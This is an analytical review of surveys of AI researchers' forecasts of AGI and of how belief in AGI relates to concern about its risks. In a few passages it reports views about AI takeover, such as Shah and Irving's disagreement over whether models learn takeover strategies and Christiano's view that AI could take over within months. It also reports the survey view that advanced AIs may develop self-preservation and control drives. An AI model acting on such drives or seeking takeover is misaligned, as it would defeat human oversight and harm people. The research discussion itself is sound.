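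The cases are most informative about AGI that developers build by extending current methods, and reveal little about a machine with a quite different design. Even specialists who expect AGI to resemble current models disagree about how to extrapolate from them. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind has given one reason for being a little less worried. He argues that developers will mostly train models on tasks lasting a week or at most a month, which is too short for taking over the world to be a viable strategy, so the models will not learn to attempt it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving called this "a completely wrong argument". They disagree about whether a system will carry what it learns from short tasks into situations unlike any in its training.

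According to OpenAI's study, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap between the two kinds of research. In GPT-6 Astra, the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a system learns from rewards for what it does, and OpenAI could not find the exact cause. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence about the next, even when the same company builds both.

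## Surveys of whether and when researchers expect AGI

The psychological claim is about people who disbelieve in AGI, so it matters how many there are. Pollsters have asked AI researchers about human-level machines for more than fifty years, but mostly about when such machines will arrive. We can learn much less from the answers about whether researchers think the machines can be built.

### The 2026 forecasts

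The Forecasting Research Institute comes closest to separating the two questions. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers and superforecasters. In the panel's eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the institute asked about AGI under its own strict definition, a commercial system that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work for no more than five times the cost.

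The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. The institute also asked when AGI would arrive if it came by then. The median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047.

The 2050 estimate leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not come this century. Someone who held the median view on both questions would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 80% × 50%, or 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. For this person, the chance of AGI would pass 50% in the late 2050s.

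The remaining 20% includes scenarios in which AGI arrives in the twenty-second century, governments ban it, wars stop the research, or machines are capable enough but too expensive to count, so it measures not just disbelief that AGI is possible.

### Forecasting what a panel will agree on

The institute asked for the probability that more than 50% of LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists, rather than asking directly whether it would exist. Since AGI has no accepted test, a vote at least gives the question a definite answer, but panelists have to predict their colleagues' judgments as well as the technology. Someone who is certain that AGI is coming, but expects experts to keep raising the standard, might answer 70%. A follower of Searle might think that no program can be intelligent, expect most of the panel to accept a good imitation, and answer 90%.

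Similar wording had already caused a dispute. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported the first LEAP survey in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked respondents what percentage of panelists would then choose each description as the best match. The average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which the report presented as the chances of those scenarios.

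Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A panelist who predicts that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" may be sure of that figure or only guessing, and in either case it doesn't show how likely the panelist thinks rapid progress is. Similarly, predicting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote is different from giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning. The institute accepted the objection and changed its wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The question about AGI in 2026 avoids this problem because it asks for the probability that the share will pass 50%.

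Critics also complained that the slowest scenario was already ambitious. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Someone who expected AI to stagnate had no scenario that fit. A coauthor of the report replied that panelists were picking the closest match, so "slow" included anything slower. That is a reasonable way to run a survey, but the results don't show how many panelists expected almost no progress.

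### Surveys from 1972 to 2023

In 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled people at a lecture series in London. Most thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). This is one of the few such forecasts old enough to check, and the majority was right by any demanding definition of human-level intelligence.

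The first well-known modern survey dates from 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a median estimate of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Their standard for HLMI was easier to meet than the one AI Impacts uses, and their sample leaned toward enthusiasts. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that only 29 of the 170 respondents came from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI and so were unlikely to consider it impossible.

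AI Impacts has tried to avoid this problem since 2016 by writing to everyone who recently published at leading AI venues. It asks some of them about HLMI and others about the full automation of labor, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 results, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results.

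| AI Impacts survey | People who answered | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys and by thirteen years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. AI Impacts also expanded its survey from two venues to six in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found that the expansion had no notable effect on opinion.

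Other researchers ran a survey in late 2019, which also suggests that forecasts changed little before 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a combined forecast of a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The researchers also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, whose forecast had moved later, from 2062 to 2076. This group was small and the change was not statistically significant, but it gives no sign of a steady shift toward earlier dates.

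### What happens to people who think "never"

A median year can hide disbelief, depending on which answers the survey allows. Müller and Bostrom asked for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing, and let people answer "never" to each. Of the 170 respondents, 28 answered "never" for 90%, seven for 50% and two for 10%. Someone who answered "never" for 90% may still think HLMI is quite likely, but less than 90% likely. The two who answered "never" for 10% are the real disbelievers, since they put the chance of HLMI ever existing below 10%. The averages left out all the "never" answers, so they describe only people who named a year.

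AI Impacts collects three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent. Grace and colleagues then fit a gamma distribution to the three points, which gives a smooth curve of how the probability that HLMI is feasible grows over time. Every such curve eventually rises to 100%, so the fit represents each respondent as certain that HLMI will become feasible one day, whatever they believe.

A respondent might give HLMI a 2% chance within 10 years, 4% within 20 and 10% within 50, and think that if it has not come by then, it never will. A gamma curve through these points reaches 50% after about 300 years and keeps rising. In the analysis, the respondent therefore counts as someone who expects HLMI on a very long timeline, despite being 90% sure that it will never exist.

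The combined forecast is the average of all the individual curves, which hides disbelievers further. Suppose a tenth of the field thinks HLMI is impossible, and their curves stay near zero for the rest of the century. The average then reaches 50% when the other nine tenths average about 56%. Since their curves are rising, this happens only a few years later than it would without the disbelievers. A headline date of 2047 could therefore reflect a field with hardly any disbelievers or one with a fair number. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, stresses that fitting the curves and combining them both depend on the analyst's judgment.

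LEAP's two-part question is better for surveying skeptics. Panelists first say how likely AGI is before 2100 and then say when, so a skeptic can answer 3% to the first part and still answer the second honestly.

Newspaper reports also tend to omit the conditions attached to the HLMI dates. Müller and Bostrom and AI Impacts both told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". AI Impacts also told them to consider feasibility, not adoption. The 2047 date is therefore a forecast of when HLMI becomes possible if there is no great war or collapse of research. Someone who sees a 20% chance of a disruption that would delay HLMI past 2047 should use 40%, not 50%, as the probability of HLMI by that date when estimating overall risk.

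### Two ways to move the date

AI Impacts asks every question about timing in two forms, and each respondent sees only one. Half the respondents get fixed probabilities and name the years by which HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half get fixed years and estimate how likely HLMI is within, for example, 10, 20 and 50 years.

The two forms of the question should give the same curve. In 2023, however, people who answered with years put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2040, 17 years away, while people who answered with probabilities put it at 2057, 34 years away. The same difference appeared in 2016 and 2022. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight.

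One possible explanation is that the numbers in the question influence people's answers. Asking for the year by which HLMI has a 90% chance of existing implies that 90% is a sensible level of confidence, whereas someone asked for the probability 10 years from now can simply give a low number. If this is right, asking for a year also discourages people from expressing doubt about feasibility, since a person who thinks HLMI will probably never exist has no natural year to give.

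The difference between tasks and occupations is even larger. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116, 69 years later. A job consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than a human worker can also do every job. If respondents understood both questions as intended, their date for full automation should be no later than their date for HLMI.

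Grace and colleagues do not know what causes this, but suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume no major disruption. People who answered about full automation had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties, including physical ones, that the phrase "every task" does not bring to mind. They may also have been thinking about when employers would replace people, although they were instructed not to.

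A later report makes that last explanation more believable. In their review of AGI forecasting for RAND, Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor in this survey as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability, although the survey's definition includes the words "Think feasibility, not adoption". If specialists reviewing such surveys can read adoption into the question, so can a respondent with fifteen minutes for the survey.

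These effects are larger than the thirteen-year change between 2022 and 2023, but they do not account for it. AI Impacts used the same forms in both years, and even the later of the two HLMI dates in 2023, 34 years ahead, was closer than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022. Researchers did come to expect HLMI sooner, but how soon is much less certain, and a single date from one of these surveys is a poor guide to what any particular researcher believes.

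### Who answers

A survey can also mislead if people with one opinion are more willing to take part. Researchers who think human-level AI is unrealistic, for example, might well ignore an invitation to forecast when it will arrive. AI Impacts received answers from 21% of the researchers it contacted in 2016 and about 15% in 2023.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, defends the survey mainly against the charge that worried people inflated its estimates of extinction risk, but much of the defense also applies to its forecasts of AGI. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts paid participants, so they had a reason to answer even if the subject bored them. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. If many researchers found the subject ridiculous, more of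 them should have quit at the questions about machines that can do everything.

Some groups responded less often. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to respond as researchers in general, and those who responded expected HLMI 11 years earlier than people from other regions. A more representative sample would probably have made the combined date a little earlier.

AI Impacts also knows of a few researchers who refused to take part because of their opinions, and a very small informal poll suggested that this might explain about 10% of refusals. Its author doubts that the true figure is so high. Even if it is, and all of those researchers think AGI is impossible, they make up only 8.5% of everyone invited (10% of the 85% who did not answer). Non-response could therefore hide a noticeable minority of people who think AGI is impossible, but hardly a majority.

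LEAP has a different weakness, which is that its 339 original experts are not a random sample, because the institute picks prominent people whom policymakers might consult. They are not all enthusiasts, however. The panel as a whole expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, and Arvind Narayanan, who distrusts estimates of existential risk from AI, co-wrote the first report.

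### Forecasts that can now be checked

Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Nobody can yet score a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2050, but some of the people who make such predictions have also predicted smaller developments.

In 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical problems chosen in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one of them by the time of the survey. In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI settled a second.

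A 60% forecast of something that happens is a decent one. Its Brier score is 0.4², or 0.16, where zero is perfect and always saying 50% scores 0.25. A panelist who said 30% scores 0.49. The experts did worse on timing. A steady chance of about 6% a year adds up to 60% over 15 years, so an expert who thought the solution equally likely to come at any time would have been very surprised to see it so soon.

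AI Impacts asked about the same kind of problem in 2023. Respondents thought that AI would need 27 years, until 2050, to have an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. This is three years after their date for HLMI, which by definition can do every task that a human mathematician can. The two dates are hard to reconcile, although the estimates came from partly different people and the three-year difference may be chance. In the December 2024 survey, the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054, which made the forecast even less accurate.

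In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts of AI progress with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. FrontierMath is a set of problems that might each take a mathematics doctoral student several days. The median expert on the LEAP forecasting panel expected AI to solve 75% of them by 2030, but AI reached 94% in September 2026. Todd, who was on the panel and more optimistic than most, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026.

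The panel also underestimated progress in programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026. The best score was already 53% by the end of 2025, according to Todd. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

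Todd's explanation of his own errors probably applies to others. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last. Many of his forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as a small step, though it often takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

There is reason for caution about Todd's verdict, because the misses all come from one short period and mostly share one cause, so they are closer to a single large error than to a dozen independent ones. Forecasters were also right about some important things. Most correctly expected little effect on economic growth and employment by now. Todd's own forecast of the industry's revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

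A larger problem is that results on tests are hard to extend to AGI. If experts expected progress in mathematics later than it came, they may be making the same mistake about AGI. But mathematics may instead be a worse sign of general intelligence than people used to think. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in mid-2026 fit this second interpretation, since they were good at engineering but poor at independent research. A machine can check mathematical proofs and computer programs, but it often can't check more general work. The forecasting record is a good reason to distrust anyone who is confident that AGI is many decades away, but it doesn't establish that AGI is close, and it has little bearing on arguments that AGI is impossible.

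### The revisions of November 2026

The LEAP forecasts of AGI are from the spring, before the mathematical results and METR's November 5 estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Several well-known forecasters changed their minds within days of that estimate.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress. They forecast when AI will reach the level of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. By November 10, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed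 down.

Their argument depends on what causes the acceleration. METR guessed that AI's own contribution to research might account for about 80% of it. If so, better models speed up the work that produces still better models, and the pace should keep rising. If the speed-up came mainly from money and computing power, it would last only as long as companies could keep increasing both. METR's estimate was also rough, and METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times.

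*Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes other revised forecasts. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and wants developers to pause. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He thinks most of the evidence was available months earlier, and that the sudden revisions mainly show that people had been slow to respond to it.

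He also notes that there are still many skeptics, and they have some reason not to change their minds. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks at a single company, and people who doubt that current methods can produce good judgment in open-ended work never expected those tasks to be the obstacle. Landgrebe and Smith's argument about complex systems is not about the speed of progress. Evidence that AI is improving faster counts much more strongly against "not for fifty years" than against "never".

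The people who revised their timelines were also atypical, because all of them had already thought AGI was feasible and most had expected it fairly soon. No survey has yet shown whether the thousands of researchers who answer the AI Impacts surveys have revised theirs.

### How common is disbelief?

The share of researchers who say "never" depends heavily on how they are asked. In Etzioni's 2016 survey, a quarter of respondents chose "never", and 22% of the researchers Gates interviewed gave that answer. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 4% thought high-level machine intelligence had less than a 50% chance of ever existing, and about 1% gave it less than a 10% chance.

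The results differ partly because Müller and Bostrom surveyed many attendees of AGI conferences, while Etzioni surveyed fellows of an established academic association. Another reason is that Etzioni asked about superintelligence, which someone may consider impossible while accepting that human-level AI is possible. The form of the answer probably matters too. A researcher who thinks there is a 40% chance that superintelligence will ever exist has to choose between "never" and a date, and "never" is the more likely option, even though the researcher is far from ruling superintelligence out. If asked for a probability instead, the same researcher would answer 40% and would not be counted as a disbeliever.

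LEAP's result is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. At least half of its experts gave AGI an 80% chance or more of arriving before 2100, under a definition that many critics of AI hype would accept as demanding. The median does not show how the lower half answered, and some of them may have given probabilities close to zero.

Current evidence suggests that perhaps a few percent of AI researchers think AGI is practically impossible, and up to a quarter say "never" when they have to choose one answer. Many more think that it is decades away or that current methods will not achieve it. Anyone studying whether disbelief in AGI leads researchers to ignore its risks will therefore find few outright disbelievers, and must rely mostly on evidence from people who think AGI is distant.

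## Surveys that ask about both feasibility and concern

If disbelief in AGI leads researchers to ignore its dangers, those who doubt that it will come should worry less than those who expect it. Most surveys can't show whether this is true, because they report forecasts and worries separately. One exception is a survey by University College London (UCL), which compared the worries of researchers who think AGI is inevitable with those of researchers who do not.

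### Researchers who think AGI is inevitable

In June and July 2024, the UCL team invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers to take a survey and received 4,260 usable responses. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report that 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. The team also asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories by hand.

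| Greatest worry | Researchers who think AGI is inevitable | Researchers who do not |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk or alignment | 5% | 1% |
| Hype | 2% | 10% |
| Privacy | 5% | 2% |

Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were about five times as likely as disbelievers to name existential risk or alignment, as the psychological claim predicts. The disbelievers' complaints about hype explain little of this difference. If they had shared the believers' other worries in the same proportions, about 4.6% of them would still have named existential risk or alignment. But about 95% of the believers named something else, so believing that AGI is coming rarely makes its dangers a researcher's greatest worry.

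"Inevitable" is also a stronger word than "feasible". A researcher who thinks people could build AGI but may choose not to should disagree that it is inevitable. The disbelievers in the table therefore probably include many who accept that AGI is feasible, and outright skeptics might differ more from believers than these figures suggest. The UCL team did not define AGI either, so respondents may have had different systems in mind.

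Believers were more fearful, but they were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, which 29% of all respondents favored and 40% opposed. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) adds that they more often thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. People who expect machines to match human scientists have more reason to expect both new medicines and new dangers than people who think the talk of AGI is hype. O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, in which 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public.

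### Doubt about current methods

People who doubt that current methods will produce AGI may still favor caution. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people, two thirds of whom worked in universities, for a report on the future of the field. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. If the same people answered both questions, at least 53% of them gave both answers.

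Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, so those who answered about AGI may have had stronger opinions on it than the others. The 77% is also a loose measure of caution, because researchers who think AGI is impossible have a reason not to pursue it even if they aren't worried about its risks. Caution also didn't usually mean wanting to stop research. The Decoder reports that 70% opposed a pause, though 82% wanted AGI to be under public control.

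### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked more closely at the beliefs behind researchers' concern. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated their familiarity with several ideas from AI safety and their agreement with nine statements, which Field based on objections from 42 of Gates's interviews.

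The answers fell into two clusters. People with the "controllable tool" view tended to agree that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they misbehave, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

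Many respondents did not fit neatly into either cluster. Of the whole sample, 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract gives 78%) and 43% thought such risks were overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Someone might agree with both if, for example, they think the risk is 2% but keep hearing that it is 50%.

Only 27% thought existing machine learning methods could produce AGI. At least half of the sample therefore thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks but did not agree that existing methods could lead to AGI, a combination that also appeared in the AAAI survey.

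How far away people thought AGI was mattered more, at least in what they said. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and this answer correlated strongly with other beliefs. However, the statement combines a forecast with an attitude. Someone who expects AGI in 2100 and wants to start preparing now has to disagree with it, and so does someone who expects AGI next year.

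Field suspects that much skepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence (another name for instrumental incentives) well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15% thought we can always just turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others.

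These differences are suggestive, but the overall relationship is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so the two answers share about 5% of their variation (the square of −0.23).

Field doesn't test whether familiarity predicts concern better than belief in feasibility does, and none of the nine statements is about whether AGI is possible. The closest one, that existing methods can produce AGI, does not appear in Field's diagram, which shows only correlations of at least 0.25. The correlation for familiarity with instrumental convergence was also too weak to be included. Beliefs about control, such as whether people can simply turn an AI off, seem to predict concern better than either that statement or familiarity does.

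A respondent's job may also matter more than familiarity. Respondents rated their agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. These averages imply a correlation of roughly −0.4 between being a safety researcher and agreeing with the statement. Safety researchers were also more confident that existing methods can produce AGI. But the sample included at most about ten of them, and most came from the fellowship program that supported the survey. A handful of people who know the literature, expect AGI and worry about it could account for much of the link between familiarity and concern in the whole sample.

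Field also tested whether reading a short text would change participants' views. Each participant read one of four texts, assigned at random, and then rated the nine statements again. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology: an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of rapid AI progress, *Situational Awareness*. The fourth, included for comparison, was a WIRED article about preventing the misuse of AI. Participants found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the increase could have been due to chance.

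Field takes this as a sign that the two views of AI are hard to shift, but the experiment was probably too small to show that. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes of reading is also a weak test of whether unfamiliarity causes skepticism, since becoming familiar with a literature takes much longer.

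### What questions about extinction measure

Only 3% of UCL's respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or the effect on jobs (7%). O'Donovan and colleagues consider this a corrective to AI safety researchers' emphasis on long-term, speculative risks. Karanam, who did most of the coding, points out in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a larger group, 4% of respondents, worried about the alignment or control of advanced AI.

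Half of the respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a probability of 5% or more that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. This result is compatible with UCL's, despite giving a very different impression, because UCL asked for a single greatest worry and AI Impacts asked for a probability. A researcher who is certain that AI will spread misinformation, and thinks it has a 5% chance of causing extinction, might reasonably name either one as the greater worry. The two surveys therefore don't show that 97% of researchers dismiss existential risk or that half of them are very worried about it.

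Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey emphasized "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how extinction would come about, what the AI would be able to do, or when. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. She thought at least one survey should ask them, though not to the exclusion of everything else.

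More specific questions sometimes receive higher estimates. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. The median was 5% among those asked about AI in general, even though loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction and so can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered the two versions, and a described route to disaster is probably easier to imagine. This supports van Erven's view that the numbers are unreliable, but it also suggests that clearer scenarios might raise them.

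Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the survey and declined to take part. For some questions, respondents had to assume that people will eventually build HLMI, and Dietterich observed that not every researcher takes this for granted. Skeptics can still answer under that assumption, but readers may mistake the resulting risk estimates for estimates of the overall risk. Refusals like Dietterich's may also leave too few skeptics in the sample. Dietterich also doubted that most people who answer such surveys analyze the risks carefully.

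AI Impacts has asked one of these conditional questions since 2016. Respondents assume that HLMI exists and divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median probability for "extremely bad", such as human extinction, was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But the expected date of HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

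Someone who keeps conditional and overall risk apart might well give the same estimate after coming to expect HLMI sooner, since an earlier arrival doesn't necessarily change what HLMI would do. But the constant median is weak evidence that researchers reason this way. Most people answer with round numbers, so many could have moved from 1% to 4%, or from 6% to 10%, without changing a median of 5%. Each survey also had mostly different respondents, so the medians do not show whether individuals who came to expect HLMI sooner became more worried. UCL's comparison addresses this question more directly, but it is about whether AGI will come, not when.

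### Catastrophe without AGI

Researchers can also expect AI to cause a catastrophe without having any opinion about AGI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts about 24 risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can revise their answers over several rounds. The experts estimated the chance that each risk would lead to catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments took no additional precautions. The questions did not depend on anyone building AGI.

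On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The figure was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21% for cyberattacks and weapons, and about 17% for misaligned AI. They thought pragmatic, cost-effective precautions would roughly halve these three figures.

The numbers are so high partly because the survey defined "catastrophe" broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires ten times as much financial damage. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The experts also rated only the risks in their own fields, and people may specialize in a risk because they think it is serious.

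Even with a stricter threshold, someone who is sure that AGI will never exist could expect a disastrous AI-enabled cyberattack. A survey that asks about "catastrophic risks from AI" can therefore find widespread concern among people who don't believe in AGI. These people could also agree with Field's statement that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, because it doesn't mention AGI.

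### Calls to slow down

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a survey from late 2026 in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. This does not necessarily contradict the AAAI result, in which 70% opposed a pause, because slowing development can be a much milder measure than pausing it, and some researchers could favor one and oppose the other. It is also hard to infer what researchers believe about AGI from their support for slowing down, since they could be concerned about unemployment or cyberattacks instead.

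In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies were more explicit about their reasons. They wrote that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one.

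Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, signed, commenting that companies are "very close" to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Zhao expects this to bring unprecedented risks. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that creates better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and wrote that countries and companies must coordinate to slow down in order to survive.

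Because employees chose whether to sign the statement, the number of signatures doesn't show what proportion of them are worried. Those who doubted that AGI was near, or who saw no danger in it, had little reason to sign, and others who agreed with the statement may have kept quiet for fear of annoying their employers. The signatures do show that many of the people building these systems expect rapid progress and fear where it could lead. By contrast, UCL's respondents who thought AGI inevitable were unusually keen on fast development.

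### The four combinations

A researcher may think AGI is feasible or infeasible, and may or may not worry about advanced AI. Each of the four combinations has at least one defender in print.

| | Worried | Not worried |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is feasible | Shengjia Zhao, who thinks it is close and expects unprecedented risks | Yann LeCun, who expects machines to outsmart people but is not worried about human extinction |
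| AGI is infeasible or utterly implausible | Luciano Floridi, who thinks machines will not think but worries about what digital systems can do | Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who think AGI is impossible and that machines will never rule the world |

Floridi's concern cannot be about AGI itself, since he does not expect anyone to build it. One of Field's respondents similarly wrote that neural networks could never produce AGI but that people could certainly use AI where it was inappropriate, for example to control a vehicle directly. The neuroscientist who spoke to Gates came closer to worrying about AGI itself, judging that the risk would be high if AGI were built but that AGI was unlikely in the next few decades.

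These examples show that people can hold all four combinations of views, but not how common each one is. UCL's figures suggest that researchers who don't think AGI is inevitable rarely have existential risk as their greatest worry. Many of them may still be worried about other effects of AI, as Floridi is.

### Why belief and concern might go together

UCL's comparison shows a correlation, which could have several explanations. The simplest is that belief in feasibility leads to concern. A researcher who becomes convinced that people can build AGI has a new reason to read about its dangers, and may find the arguments persuasive. People who make the psychological claim usually assume an explanation of this kind.

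People's attitudes to the risks of AGI could also influence whether they believe it is possible. Someone who becomes interested in AGI, perhaps after reading a frightening book, may spend time with people who expect it soon and come to share their forecasts. People who have built a career on preventing a danger may be reluctant to conclude that it will never arise. A researcher who dislikes talk of catastrophe may look harder for reasons why AGI is impossible.

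A third factor, such as working on AI safety, could also lead to both belief and concern. Suppose 1,000 researchers answer a survey, and 100 of them work on AI safety. Among the safety researchers, 90% expect AGI and 90% are worried. Among the other 900, 30% expect AGI and 20% are worried. Within each group, people who expect AGI are no more likely to be worried than people who do not. In the whole sample, however, 135 of the 360 who expect AGI are worried (37.5%), compared with 135 of the 640 who do not (21%). The survey would show a clear link between belief and concern even though neither affected the other. Field's small group of safety researchers may have had a similar effect.

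A willingness to speculate could have the same result. According to AAAI, the field went through several "winters" after researchers promised too much, and researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom did so instead, by AAAI's account, and willingness to speculate has long divided those who are concerned about AI. Someone who avoids such questions will probably neither predict AGI nor worry much about what it would do. Field cites a related distinction that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt draws between an engineering approach, which starts from the problems of existing systems, and a philosophical one, which considers very advanced systems in the abstract.

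UCL's results give some support to the idea that belief in AGI and concern about AI have a common cause. Researchers who thought AGI inevitable worried more about both existential risk and privacy, saw more benefits in AI and more often wanted it developed quickly. Belief in AGI might explain the concern about existential risk, but it is less likely to explain the concern about privacy, which is already a problem with existing systems. A general impression that AI is powerful and will become more so could account for all of these attitudes, though belief in AGI could also increase concern directly.

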